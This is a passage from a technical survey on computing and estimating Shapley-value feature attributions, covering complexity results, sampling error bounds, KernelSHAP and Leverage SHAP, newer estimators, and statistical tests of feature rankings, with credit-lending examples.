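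The first two rows show how much the difficulty of computing exact scores depends on the choice of output. Exact scores are easy to compute for a sum of trees because they are the sums of the individual trees' scores. This additivity doesn't hold for a majority vote, because the effect of changing one tree's vote depends on how the others voted. TreeSHAP's exact scores for an ensemble's numerical output are therefore not exact scores for the class it chooses.

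Shapley values are hard to compute for neural networks even in the version with the simplest value function, which Marzouk and colleagues call baseline SHAP. This version replaces each absent feature with its value in one fixed reference input, so each coalition takes one model call and no averaging. The scores are still hard to compute because there are so many coalitions.

Marzouk and colleagues also show that interventional and baseline scores for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees remain efficient to compute when the inputs come from a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes from one feature to the next and influences their values. Such a model can represent independent features, finite datasets and many kinds of dependence between features. In principle, users of XGBoost regression models can therefore compute these scores efficiently for input distributions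 beyond the rows of a dataset.

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) gives the first exact algorithm for computing Shapley values for tensor networks, which represent a very large table of numbers as a set of smaller, linked tables. The scores are easier to compute for tensor trains, in which the small tables form a chain. Under some conditions, many processors working in parallel can compute them in time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. The paper also finds that the computation remains efficient for arbitrarily large binarized neural networks if both their width and a measure of their sparsity are fixed.

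The hardness results all describe the worst case within a family of models. A particular network's structure may make its scores easy to compute, and the direct method takes only about 14 million calls for a model with fifteen yes-or-no features. But no software can guarantee exact scores in a reasonable time for every neural network with any number of features, unless the standard beliefs about these complexity classes are wrong.

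### Why a relative error bound is out of reach

An approximate answer is sometimes much easier to compute than an exact one. For example, a rule might accept an applicant who meets at least one of several conditions, such as "high income and no debt" or "a guarantor and a long job history". Such a rule is in disjunctive normal form (DNF). Counting the applicants that a DNF rule accepts is #P-hard, but a randomized algorithm from 1989 efficiently approximates the count to within any chosen relative error.

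Arenas and colleagues prove that the scores are hard to approximate for classifiers in DNF. Unless NP = RP, no efficient randomized algorithm gets within a relative error ε of the exact score with a probability of at least 3/4, for any fixed ε below 1 (Proposition 8). This holds even when the features are independent and all inputs are equally likely.

The proof uses the fact that an algorithm with relative error below 1 must identify scores of zero, because its estimate is 0 if and only if the exact score is 0. The proof takes any set of DNF rules and adds a feature x that is sufficient for acceptance by itself. For an applicant with x = 1, adding x to a coalition guarantees acceptance. The gain is half the probability that the old rules would reject the applicant, because x would have been 1 half the time anyway.

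These gains are never negative, so x has a score of zero only if the old rules accept everyone. An algorithm that could detect zero scores could therefore determine whether a set of DNF rules rejects anyone, which is as hard as any problem in NP. If an efficient randomized algorithm could do this, then NP = RP by a known theorem.

The proof also shows why an approximate count doesn't help. Suppose the old rules accept 99.9999% of applicants. An estimate of that share with a relative error of 1% is accurate, but it gives almost no information about the 0.0001% they reject, and x's score depends on those applicants.

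Arenas and colleagues extend the result to rules for which it is easy to recognize a zero score: DNF rules in which each condition requires at most two features to be present and none to be absent. They start from the problem of distinguishing a network that contains a group of m nodes, all linked to each other, from one whose largest such group has at most m/3 nodes. They convert each network into a set of rules, using enough copies of every node to magnify the difference between the scores in the two cases beyond the permitted error. Since distinguishing the networks is NP-hard, so is approximating the scores.

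Arenas and colleagues also show that ranking two features can be as hard as scoring them. For DNF rules whose conditions each require at most three features to be present, no efficient randomized algorithm can reliably decide which of two features has the higher score, unless NP = RP. Such an algorithm could be used to compare an unknown score with a series of known ones and find two that bracket it closely enough to give an approximation that is ruled out under the same assumption. They leave open whether any natural class of classifiers has scores that are hard to compute exactly but easy to approximate within a small relative error.

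### Why sampling can still give an additive bound

These results are consistent with the fact that sampling can estimate any score to within a fixed amount if the model's outputs have a limited range, because a nonzero score can be so small that an estimate of zero is within that amount but still has a relative error of 100%.

Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a guarantor or at least two of twenty other favorable features. The features are independent, and each is present half the time. For an applicant who has all of them, the guarantor's exact score is 23/(21 · 2²¹), or about 0.0000005, because almost everyone has at least two of the other features. An estimate of 0 is within an additive tolerance of 0.02, but its relative error is 100%.

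If a sampling program draws a random order and a random input for the absent features, the guarantor would make a difference in about one of every two million draws. With forty other features instead of twenty, the rate would fall to about one in two trillion. The number of draws needed for a given relative error therefore grows exponentially with the number of features, but the number needed for a fixed additive error does not.

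This limitation is harmless for many users. A lender looking for the main reasons for a refusal doesn't need to know whether a score is 0.0000005 or twice that. If a score is at least 0.1, an additive error of 0.01 is a relative error of at most 10%. Sampling can also rank two features whose scores are far apart, even though comparing scores is hard in general.

The limitation matters when someone needs to show that a feature has no influence on the score, as an auditor might for an applicant's sex. More sampling can narrow the range around an estimate of zero, but it can't establish that the exact score is zero.

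## How the scores are estimated and which error bounds exist

The most direct way to get an additive bound is to add the features in many random orders, as in the earlier 20-order example, and report each feature's average gain as its score. Castro, Gómez and Tejada described this method for cooperative games in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009). With n features, each order requires n − 1 new coalition values. The program also needs the values of the empty and full coalitions, but it computes these once and reuses them for every order.

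According to *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013), Castro and colleagues' error bound is asymptotic, meaning it holds only as the number of samples goes to infinity. The 2013 paper derives bounds for a finite number of samples when either the range or the variance of a feature's gains is known.

### From the range of the gains to the number of orders

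Let r be the range of a feature's gains, meaning the largest possible gain minus the smallest. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of bounded random quantities, limits the chance that the average over m orders is off by ε or more. The argument is short:

- Take any t > 0. If the average is too high by at least ε, the gains' deviations from the exact score add up to at least mε, so e raised to t times that sum is at least e^(tmε). By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the expected value of the exponential divided by e^(tmε).
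- The orders are independent, so the expected value is a product of m factors, one for each order. Hoeffding proved that each factor is at most e^(t²r²/8).
- The probability is therefore at most e^(mt²r²/8 − tmε). This is smallest at t = 4ε/r², where it equals e^(−2mε²/r²).

The same limit applies to averages that are too low, which doubles the total. Setting 2e^(−2mε²/r²) equal to δ and solving for m gives

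m ≥ r² · ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

In the model f = x1 + 2·x2·x3, the gain from feature 2 is either 0.5 or 1, so its range is r = 0.5. For ε = δ = 0.05, the formula requires 185 orders. Fewer are enough for this model, where 100 orders keep the error within ε with a probability of 0.96. The formula requires more because the inequality must hold for every distribution of gains with that range.

If a user knows only that the model outputs a probability, they must allow for gains anywhere from −1 to 1, so r = 2 and the formula requires 2,952 orders. Halving ε quadruples that number, but reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 only about doubles it.

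Those 2,952 orders cover one feature and take two coalition values each, or 5,904 in total. To cover all n features at once, replace δ with δ/n. Each coalition value is also an average over background data, which could multiply the number of model calls by a hundred or more. The program can avoid this by drawing one random background row for each order, since a single gain still lies between −1 and 1 and the bound still holds. For a model that outputs a probability, with ε = δ = 0.05, the totals are:

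| Features | Orders | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,830 | 11,491 |
| 30 | 5,673 | 170,191 |
| 100 | 6,636 | 663,601 |
| 3,000 | 9,357 | 28,071,001 |

A tolerance of 0.005 would take a hundred times as many.

Few users can justify a smaller range than r = 2, because finding the true range would mean checking every coalition. The value 2 is safe but usually far too large. The range is that wide only if a feature raises the probability from 0 to 1 in one coalition and lowers it from 1 to 0 in another. If a model returns log-odds or a price, the range may have no known limit. Explanation software also tends to take a number of evaluations as input instead of a tolerance, so users don't have to consider which m would be enough. A user who has already run 200 orders can still use the formula to calculate the error bound. With r = 2 and δ = 0.05, it guarantees only that a given score is within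 0.19 of its exact value with at least 95% probability.

### What the variance adds

Most features of most models change the output a little in nearly every coalition and a lot in very few. The variance σ² measures how much the gains typically differ, whereas the range depends only on the extremes. By Chebyshev's inequality, m ≥ σ²/(δε²) orders are enough. If the gains have a standard deviation of 0.1, this bound gives 80 orders, compared with 2,952 from the range. For feature 2 of the small model, whose gains have a standard deviation of 0.25, it gives 500 orders, more than the 185 from the range.

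A user who doesn't know the variance can estimate it from the sampled gains. The usual standard error does this, but a few lucky draws can make it far too small. The empirical Bernstein bound allows for such luck. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

√(2V · ln(3/δ) / m) + 3r · ln(3/δ) / m

where V is the variance in the sample. After three identical gains, the standard error for feature 2 is 0, but this bound is 2.05, so the user learns that three orders prove nothing. After 1,000 orders with r = 2 and V = 0.01, the bound is 0.034, compared with 0.086 from Hoeffding's inequality. The user must fix the number of orders beforehand. A program that checks the bound after every order and stops at the first good result has to divide δ among the checks.

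*Bounding the Estimation Error* also proposes reducing the variance through stratified sampling, which samples each coalition size separately. Feature 2 always gains 0.5 when it enters first and 1 when it enters last, so only its gain in the middle position needs sampling. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) doesn't sample gains at all. Its algorithm estimates average values, size by size, for the coalitions that contain a feature and for those that don't, and takes the difference. It computes the averages for the very small and very large coalitions exactly, and its estimates of the rest are unbiased.

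### KernelSHAP as a regression

In order sampling, each coalition value affects only two scores: that of the feature that has just entered and that of the next one. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced for arbitrary models, uses every coalition value for every score. It approximates the value function by a sum,

v(S) ≈ v(∅) + Σ over i in S of φ(i)

and chooses the numbers φ(i) that minimize the weighted squared error

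Σ over all S with 0 < |S| < n of w(|S|) · [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ over i in S of φ(i) ]²

A coalition of size s has weight w(s) = (n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. Very small and very large coalitions get the most weight. For the empty and full coalitions, the formula divides by zero, which amounts to an infinite weight. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that KernelSHAP therefore makes the sum fit those two coalitions exactly, so the scores must add up to v(N) − v(∅).

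Why should the best-fitting sum consist of Shapley values? Under these weights, any two features occur together in coalitions with the same total weight, so the features affect each other's equations in the same way and the solution is simple:

φ(i) = [v(N) − v(∅)]/n + Σ over S of u(s) · (n·[i in S] − s) · v(S), with u(s) = (s − 1)! (n − s − 1)! / n!

Here [i in S] is 1 if S contains i and 0 otherwise, and u(s) is the regression weight divided by n − 1. If S contains i, the value of S is multiplied by u(s)·(n − s) = (s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!, which is the Shapley weight for i joining the rest of S. If S doesn't contain i, the multiplier is −s! (n − s − 1)! / n!, which is minus the Shapley weight for i joining S. The sum leaves out the empty and full coalitions, but the first term supplies their weight of 1/n each, so the result is the Shapley formula.

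For three features, all six coalitions have a weight of 1/3. Subtracting v(∅) = 1 from the values in the first section gives 0.5 for each single feature, 1 for {1, 2} and {1, 3}, and 1.5 for {2, 3}. Each feature's score is half the sum of these values over the coalitions that contain it, minus a constant that makes the scores add up to 2. The half sums are 1.25, 1.5 and 1.5 and the constant is 0.75, so the scores are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75.

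When there are many features, KernelSHAP samples coalitions with probabilities proportional to their weights and solves the regression for that sample. Suppose it draws only {1} and {2}. Scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 fit this sample perfectly and add up to 2, but two of them are wrong. A good fit to the sampled coalitions is therefore not evidence that the scores are accurate.

Paired sampling fixes the problem in this example. Whenever the program draws a coalition, it also evaluates the complement, the set of all other features. Based on the value of {2} alone, feature 2 would score 0.5. Subtracting the value of {1, 3} from the total would give it a score of 1. The best fit to both values is the average, 0.75. Adding the pair {1} and {2, 3} makes all three scores exact.

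### What is known about KernelSHAP's error

Lundberg and Lee's 2017 proof covers the regression over all coalitions, which nobody can run for a large model. For years, there was no error bound for sampled coalitions. In *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020), Covert and Lee introduced a provably unbiased variant and analyzed its variance for large samples. They also measured the bias and variance of the original and unbiased versions over 250 runs. The unbiased version is less accurate in practice. Its results varied more from run to run, which made its bias appear higher than the original's.

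*Shapley Values* (2025), a paper on paired sampling, shows that the errors of sampled KernelSHAP approach a normal distribution as the sample grows. This justifies ordinary error bars for large samples but doesn't give a minimum sample size. If the value function is a sum of separate effects, the estimate is exact once the sampled coalitions are varied enough to determine all the scores.

The first bound for a finite sample came in June 2025, eight years after the method itself. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, rewrote the regression without its constraint, which made standard results about randomized linear algebra applicable. They measure the error by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared errors of all the scores. For KernelSHAP, their theorem implies that this length is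 below ε with probability 1 − δ if the number of coalitions is on the order of

n · log n · [ R²/(δε²) + log(n/δ) ]

where R measures how far v is from being a sum of separate effects. Working out R takes the values of all 2ⁿ coalitions, and "on the order of" hides a constant factor. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues concede that users cannot put numbers into their bounds. What the theorem does establish is that KernelSHAP needs a number of coalitions that grows only slightly faster than the number of features, if R stays the same.

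The SHAP package uses none of this. By default, its KernelExplainer evaluates 2n + 2,048 coalitions for n features, each over all the background rows. This covers every coalition when a model has up to eleven features, but with a hundred features it evaluates only 2,248. The function returns one score per feature, with no standard error or interval. It can also apply regularization that sets some scores to zero. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues switched this off in their tests, and their theorem applies to the regression without it.

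### Leverage SHAP

As a rule of thumb, KernelSHAP draws coalitions in proportion to their regression weights. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, sampled them by leverage score instead, a method from regression theory. An observation's leverage score measures how much the regression solution depends on including it. The score is low for an observation that resembles many others and high for one that alone carries information about some coefficient. Formally, the leverage score of a row x of a matrix X is x(XᵀX)⁺xᵀ, where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. Statisticians already knew that sampling rows in proportion to these scores gives a nearly optimal fit from few rows.

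Computing the leverage scores of a matrix with 2ⁿ − 2 rows would normally take longer than computing the Shapley values. Musco and Witter's main discovery is that here the answer is simple. Once the constraint has been built into the matrix, a coalition of size s has a leverage score of 1/C(n, s). All the coalitions of one size together have a total of 1, whatever the size. The sampling rule is therefore:

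1. Draw a size s from 1 to n − 1, with equal probabilities.
2. Draw a coalition of that size at random.

With a hundred features, about 2% of the coalitions drawn by Musco and Witter's method have size 1 or 99. Under KernelSHAP's rule, nearly 20% do, which leaves fewer draws for the middle sizes. Musco and Witter also use paired sampling and avoid drawing the same coalition twice.

Their theorem bounds the regression's total squared error over all coalitions. For any ε > 0 and constant δ > 0, the algorithm uses an expected O(n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ)) evaluations of v. The estimated scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), and with probability 1 − δ, this error is at most 1 + ε times that of the exact scores.

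A user cares about the scores, not about the fit, so Musco and Witter derive a corollary. Under the same conditions,

Σ (estimated score − exact score)² ≤ ε · γ · Σ (exact score)²

The factor γ depends on the model and the instance. After each feature receives an equal share of v(N) − v(∅), γ is the part of the coalition values that the exact scores fail to fit, divided by the part they fit. It is 0 if v is a sum of separate effects. It is undefined if all features have equal scores, a case the corollary excludes.

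For the small model, the exact scores miss four of the six coalition values by 0.25 each. With the weights that Musco and Witter use (1/6 each), the unfitted part is 4 · 0.0625/6 = 0.0417. The fitted part is 0.0139, which is small because scores of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75 differ little from equal shares, so γ = 0.0417/0.0139 = 3. The corollary then bounds the total squared error by 4.125ε. The previous step in its proof gives a bound of 0.125ε, so the published bound can be very loose when the scores are close together.

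Musco and Witter measured γ on four datasets small enough to evaluate every coalition. The medians over 100 runs were between 0.14 and 0.40, and three quarters of the values on each dataset were below 1. In artificial games they constructed with larger γ, the errors of KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP grew as γ increased. So γ seems to reflect a real difficulty in estimating the scores, but it can't be computed this way for larger models, which have too many coalitions to evaluate.

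### How much the new sampling rule helps

To measure the errors, Musco and Witter trained XGBoost models on eight datasets from the SHAP package and took TreeSHAP's exact scores as the truth. The table gives the mean over 100 runs of the total squared error divided by the sum of the squared scores, for a sample of ten coalitions per feature:

| Dataset | Basic KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP in the SHAP package | Leverage SHAP |
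|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.030 | 0.0030 | 0.00025 |
| Adult | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.0042 |
| NHANES | 0.054 | 0.0071 | 0.0051 |
| Communities | 0.118 | 0.023 | 0.014 |

Leverage SHAP had on average half the error of the package's version across all the datasets and sample sizes where sampling was necessary. It removed over 90% of the error on California, which has eight features, but 25% to 32% on NHANES.

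Most of the gain over basic KernelSHAP comes from pairing rather than leverage scores. On Communities, pairing alone reduced the error from 0.118 to 0.026, while leverage scores alone reduced it only to 0.067. The package already samples in pairs, so its users have less to gain from switching.

The square root of the 0.014 error is 0.12, so the vector of errors is 12% as long as the vector of scores, not 1.4%. A feature with a small score can still have the wrong sign, and errors in the order of the features have to be measured separately. All these models were tree ensembles, because exact scores are available for them. The results are therefore weaker evidence about neural networks, where estimates are needed.

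The released program differs slightly from the algorithm in the theorem because it fixes the number of coalitions of each size in advance instead of drawing it at random. Musco and Witter believe that the guarantee still holds but have not proved it, so the program is, strictly speaking, a heuristic. In their tests, the two versions performed about equally well.

### Estimators and bounds since 2025

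*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) proposes fitting a better approximation to v than a sum. The method fits a substitute for v whose exact Shapley values are easy to compute, such as a tree model. It then uses sampling to estimate the scores of v minus the substitute, and adds these to the substitute's exact scores. A better substitute leaves less to estimate. A linear substitute performed about as well as Leverage SHAP. With enough samples, a tree substitute had errors several orders of magnitude smaller on some datasets.

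With order sampling, if the substitute is within 0.05 of v for every coalition, the leftover gains lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Their range r is then 0.2 instead of 2, so 30 orders give the same error bound as 2,952 would without the substitute. However, verifying the 0.05 limit requires checking every coalition.

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) points out that if a program skips the correction and reports the substitute's own Shapley values, the result may never converge to the exact scores, even with unlimited evaluations. KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP avoid this problem because the special weights in their regression ensure that the best-fitting sum has the right Shapley values even when it fits badly. The paper reports that the same is true of polynomials under a suitable weighting and constraint.

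A bound with explicit constants arrived in 2026. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, treat the errors of all the scores as one vector instead of bounding each score and adding up the failure probabilities. They draw sizes in proportion to 1/√(s(n − s)), halfway between the rules of KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP. The Euclidean length of the error is then below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

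4 · n · D · C² · ln(2/δ) / ε²

coalition values, provided ε is not too large. C is the largest absolute value of any coalition. D depends only on n and the type of score, and for Shapley values it is always below π², or about 9.9.

For a model with 100 features that outputs a probability, C can be 0.5, because subtracting 0.5 from every coalition value leaves the scores unchanged. With ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is then about 1.2 million coalition values. Guaranteeing the same total error through Hoeffding's inequality would require every score to be within 0.005, which takes about 66 million values. But order sampling has the better bound for a user who only needs each score to be within 0.05, since it then requires only about 657,000.

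The algorithm that gives the paper its name subtracts a running average from the coalition values. If the values all lie between 0.7 and 0.8, for example, it works with differences of about 0.05. Li and colleagues prove that this reduces the expected squared error compared with using the unadjusted values, apart from a term that quickly becomes negligible. In their tests on twelve datasets, the algorithm did consistently well for other members of the Shapley family, such as the Banzhaf value, but unbiased KernelSHAP was sometimes much more accurate for the Shapley value.

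Pairing each sampled coalition with its complement always helps an unbiased estimator of this kind if the coalition values all have the same sign. Pairing can increase the error when coalitions and their complements tend to have opposite signs, which explains why earlier experiments with it gave mixed results.

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) splits the error of a regression estimate into a main term, which behaves like an ordinary sampling average, and a remainder. If coalition values are bounded and the main term has typical size, sampling on the order of n log² n coalitions is enough to control the remainder for Leverage SHAP, and on the order of n log⁴ n is enough for KernelSHAP. These are upper bounds on the required sample size with unknown constants, so they don't prove that KernelSHAP is slower.

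Fewer results establish how many evaluations are necessary. Musco and Witter describe a game in which every coalition is worth 0, except possibly one unknown coalition. An algorithm that can only query v needs on the order of 2ⁿ evaluations to determine whether that exception exists. This rules out an efficient relative error bound for arbitrary models, even without complexity theory. For additive error, they cite a result that linear regression with n unknowns needs on the order of n/ε observations in the worst case. That limit applies to regression in general, so a method that exploits the particular matrix involved in Shapley values might need fewer.

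### Which bounds a user can evaluate

To put a number on an error, a user has to know every quantity in the bound. Most of the recent theorems fail this test:

| Bound | What the user must know | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, for order sampling | Range of the gains | Before the run |
| Empirical Bernstein, for order sampling | Range and sample variance of the gains | After the run |
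| Li and colleagues, for unbiased sampling of coalitions | Largest absolute coalition value | Before the run |
| Normal approximation, for KernelSHAP | The sampled coalition values | After the run, but only approximate |
| Musco and Witter, for Leverage SHAP | γ and a constant that the theorem leaves open | Neither |
| Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, for KernelSHAP | R and a constant that the theorem leaves open | Neither |

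The regression methods are usually more accurate, but most of the bounds that a user can evaluate apply to simpler samplers. A lender who has to document a score's error may therefore prefer a less accurate estimator. Running KernelSHAP several times with different random draws shows how much its scores vary, but it can't reveal an error that all the runs share. None of the bounds in the table account for a poor choice of background data.

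### Networks that predict the scores

A bank that explains millions of decisions may not want to sample thousands of coalitions for each. FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a neural network to output the scores directly. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) describes the general scheme for such methods. The developer chooses a function with adjustable parameters and trains it to match exact or estimated Shapley values by minimizing a loss. Each explanation then takes a single pass through the network.

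Training minimizes the average loss over many instances, and a small average doesn't limit the error for any one of them. Suppose a test shows that a network's mean squared error for a feature's score is 0.0001 for applicants like those it will serve. By Markov's inequality, at most 4% of them have an error above 0.05. This guarantee is useful for the group, but a refused applicant can't tell whether she is among the 4%. If she is unlike the applicants in the test, the 4% limit doesn't apply to her. Sampling bounds don't have this weakness because they apply to each instance separately.

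*Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) presents a model that computes its prediction from its own estimated Shapley values and includes statements about the error of each score. The proofs assume that training has minimized the loss perfectly or, in a relaxed version, down to ε². Training a neural network does not guarantee that either condition holds for a new instance. A user can check an individual explanation by running a sampler with a known error bound on the same instance, but this requires the computation that the network was meant to avoid.

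### Thousands of features

Images and texts can have thousands of features. In a text, these are usually tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model takes as input. For 3,000 features, order sampling's bound requires 28 million model calls at a tolerance of 0.05. That tolerance is too large to be useful, because if 3,000 scores add up to 1, their average is 0.00033. A tolerance of 0.0003 would require about 780 billion calls, which would take nearly 250 years for a model that processes a hundred inputs per second.

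KernelSHAP's default budget is also small at this size. It covers n + 1,024 pairs of complementary coalitions. Each pair provides only one equation for the scores, because all the scores must add up to a fixed total, so the sum inside a coalition determines the sum outside it. For 3,000 tokens, the regression therefore has 4,024 equations for n − 1 = 2,999 unknowns, which leaves few extra equations to average out the errors.

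In the largest tests, Chen, Seshadri and colleagues estimated scores for CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 features, using up to 100,000 coalitions. They had to rewrite the sampling procedure because the number of coalitions of middle size has 923 digits and overflows ordinary arithmetic. The regression also becomes slow to solve, because the work per coalition grows with the square of the number of features. For estimators that avoid the regression, such as unbiased KernelSHAP, this work grows only in proportion to the number of features. In these tests, such estimators were faster but less accurate for the same number of samples. The model was again tree-based, so each evaluation took far less computation than a call to a language model.

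Merging tokens into sentences reduces the number of players but changes the game, so a sentence's score can differ from the sum of its tokens' scores. Suppose the output is 1 if three tokens are all present and 0 otherwise. Each token then scores 1/3. If two of the tokens are merged into one player, that player scores 1/2, not 2/3.

Another way to save calls is to train a substitute for v that takes less compute to run, and sample that instead. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) does this to decide which pieces of context a language model should keep. Its error bound has two parts. One is Hoeffding's bound for all the players at once, which shrinks as the program samples more orders. The other is twice the substitute's largest error on any coalition, because each gain is the difference between two values, and both may be wrong. If the substitute can be off by 0.02, each score can be off by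 0.04 however many orders the program samples.

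## Whether the reported order of features is right

For a user who mainly looks at the order of the features, an error in a score matters only if it changes that order. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) gives the example of a scientist who uses a disease-risk model to choose which genes to study next.

### What a guarantee on an order covers

The strictest guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every feature is in its correct place. A weaker guarantee covers only the first K places, and a still weaker one requires only that the top K features are the right ones, in any order. An even looser version also allows a feature in the top K if its exact score is at most ε below that of the true Kth feature.

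Suppose features A, B, C and D have exact scores of 0.30, 0.20, 0.195 and 0.05, and the software reports the order A, C, B, D. It has swapped B and C, so the complete order and the set of top two features are wrong. The top feature and the set of top three are still right. The reported top two are also acceptable within a tolerance of ε = 0.01, because C's score is only 0.005 below B's.

The order also depends on how the user sorts the scores. If the user sorts by absolute size, a score of −0.12 comes before one of 0.10. A lender who wants reasons for a refusal would instead sort by how much each feature lowered the chance of approval, which puts features with positive scores last.

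### Close scores and ties

If the estimates for B and C are independent and each has a standard error of 0.005, C ranks above B in about 24% of runs. Both estimates are accurate enough for most purposes, but their order is unreliable.

Goldwasser and Hooker give a formula for the number of draws per feature at which a gap between two scores just becomes statistically significant:

m = (z / gap)² · (σ₁² + σ₂²)

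Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two features' gains, and z is 1.96 for a 5% error rate. If both standard deviations are 0.1, separating B from C takes about 3,070 draws for each feature, and four times as many if the gap is half as large.

Features 2 and 3 of the model f = x1 + 2·x2·x3 have equal exact scores, so no number of draws can show which should rank higher. After 20 random feature orderings, their estimates are equal in only 18% of runs. In the other 82%, each feature is equally likely to be ahead. More draws shrink the gap between the estimates but don't make the ranking more meaningful. *AICO* (2025) includes a test with two features that play symmetric roles in the model. Their relative ranks varied slightly between experiments under every importance measure compared, including KernelSHAP. A method that guarantees a ranking must therefore be able to report that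 the order of some features is undetermined.

### Testing an order after the run

The simplest way to check the order is to compare the features' confidence intervals. If the user divides the permitted failure probability δ among the features, all the intervals contain the true Shapley values with probability at least 1 − δ. When they do, any two features whose intervals don't overlap are in the right order. The user can confirm the top K as a set if their intervals all lie above those of the remaining features.

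Overlapping confidence intervals don't show that the reported order of two features is wrong, and a direct test may still find a difference between their scores. For example, estimates of 0.12 and 0.105, each with a standard error of 0.005, have overlapping 95% intervals, since the first starts at 0.110 and the second ends at 0.115. But the difference of 0.015 is 2.12 times its own standard error of 0.0071, which is significant at the 5% level.

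Goldwasser and Hooker's method uses such differences. It must account for the winner, the feature with the highest estimated score, being chosen from the data. Even if two features have equal exact scores, one always gets a higher estimate, so a positive gap alone is not evidence that the exact scores differ. With two features, the p-value is therefore the probability of a gap at least this large, given that the exact scores are equal and the gap is positive. This is twice the usual one-sided p-value. With more features, the method compares the winner with each of the others and uses the largest p-value.

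If that p-value is at most α, the method confirms the top rank and repeats the test for the second rank against every feature below it. It stops at the first p-value above α. The probability that any confirmed rank is wrong is at most α, provided the estimates are independent, unbiased and normally distributed with known variances. KernelSHAP meets these conditions only approximately, because it uses the same coalitions for all the scores.

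To check the error rate, Goldwasser and Hooker trained neural networks on five datasets with 12 to 30 features and explained 30 inputs from each dataset, 50 times per input. The highest error rate for any input was 4% when the test allowed 5%, and 12% when it allowed 20%. However, they treated the most common ranking among the 50 runs as correct instead of comparing the results with exact scores. Their argument that this ranking must be correct assumes that the error rate stays within the allowed limit, which is what they were testing. They could have evaluated every coalition for their smallest dataset, since 12 features form only 4,096 coalitions.

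A user whose order isn't confirmed may want to draw more samples and test again. Repeating this until the test succeeds raises the error rate above α. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two remedies:

- StableSHAP discards the samples for the two features it couldn't separate and draws new ones, using the formula above to choose how many.
- SPRT-SHAP keeps all its samples and uses a stricter test that remains valid however often the program applies it.

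StableSHAP's error rates reached but did not exceed the permitted 10% and 20%. SPRT-SHAP's stayed at or below 8%, but it rarely confirmed the order of the top five features within 50,000 samples. These figures include only inputs for which the method succeeded in at least 90% of runs, so they don't cover the hardest cases.

### Finding the top features with a stated probability

In *SHAP@k*, Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues at J.P. Morgan (2023) look for the top K features directly, with refused credit applications in mind. They aim for the relaxed guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every feature in the reported top K has an exact score at most ε below the true Kth score.

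The obvious way to achieve this is to sample until every feature's interval is narrower than ε, but that wastes effort on features that are clearly in or clearly out. Kariyappa and colleagues concentrate on the boundary instead:

1. Take the K features with the highest estimates as the provisional top K.
2. Find the feature inside this group whose interval has the lowest lower limit, and the feature outside it whose interval has the highest upper limit.
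3. Stop if that upper limit exceeds that lower limit by at most ε. Otherwise, draw more samples for these two features and start again.

The stopping rule works because, if all the intervals are correct, every feature in the group scores at least the lower limit and every other feature scores at most the upper limit. If the program has left out a true top-K feature, the true Kth score is also at most the upper limit, so every reported feature scores no more than ε below the true Kth score.

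KernelSHAP can use the stopping rule, but only order sampling can target individual features in this way. Kariyappa and colleagues tested both versions on refused applications from four credit datasets, with K = 4, ε = 0.005 and δ = 0.000001. They filled in absent features with values from one accepted applicant, so each coalition takes one model call. The last column gives the number of calls needed for exact scores.

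| Dataset | Features | KernelSHAP, all intervals narrow | KernelSHAP, new stopping rule | Order sampling, all intervals narrow | Order sampling, targeted | All coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 61 | 221,114 | 27,632 | 397,607 | 27,982 | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11 | 6,883 | 5,593 | 10,501 | 3,184 | 2,048 |
| HELOC | 23 | 59,230 | 12,986 | 95,641 | 9,221 | 8,388,608 |
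| UCI Credit Approval | 15 | 34,336 | 7,275 | 53,460 | 14,485 | 32,768 |

The new methods reduce the number of calls by a factor of 1.2 to 14. But for the dataset with 11 features, evaluating every coalition takes fewer calls than any sampling method and gives the complete order without error. The savings are useful for the larger models, which have too many coalitions to evaluate them all.

The stated failure probability of one in a million is uncertain, because the intervals rely on a normal approximation that may be poor that far into the tails, and the program rechecks them after every new draw without widening them. The experiments measured model calls and running time, not how often the reported features were correct. The method also doesn't guarantee the order of features within the top K. Kariyappa and colleagues suggest running it for K = 1, 2, 3 and so on to establish the order,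 but leave testing this to future work.

An estimator that estimates scores well may not be good at finding the top features, as experiments in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (2025) showed. The paper proposes algorithms that use correlated observations. If the errors in two features' estimates tend to go in the same direction, they partly cancel when the features are compared, even though neither estimate is more accurate on its own.

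### SHAP's order compared with the exact order

In the most direct test of SHAP's feature order, Huang and Marques-Silva found that it almost never matched the order given by the exact Shapley values. They trained a decision tree on each of six public datasets with yes-or-no features and classes, then converted the trees into Boolean circuits to compute the exact values. For SHAP's background data, they sampled inputs uniformly so that both calculations would rest on the same assumptions.

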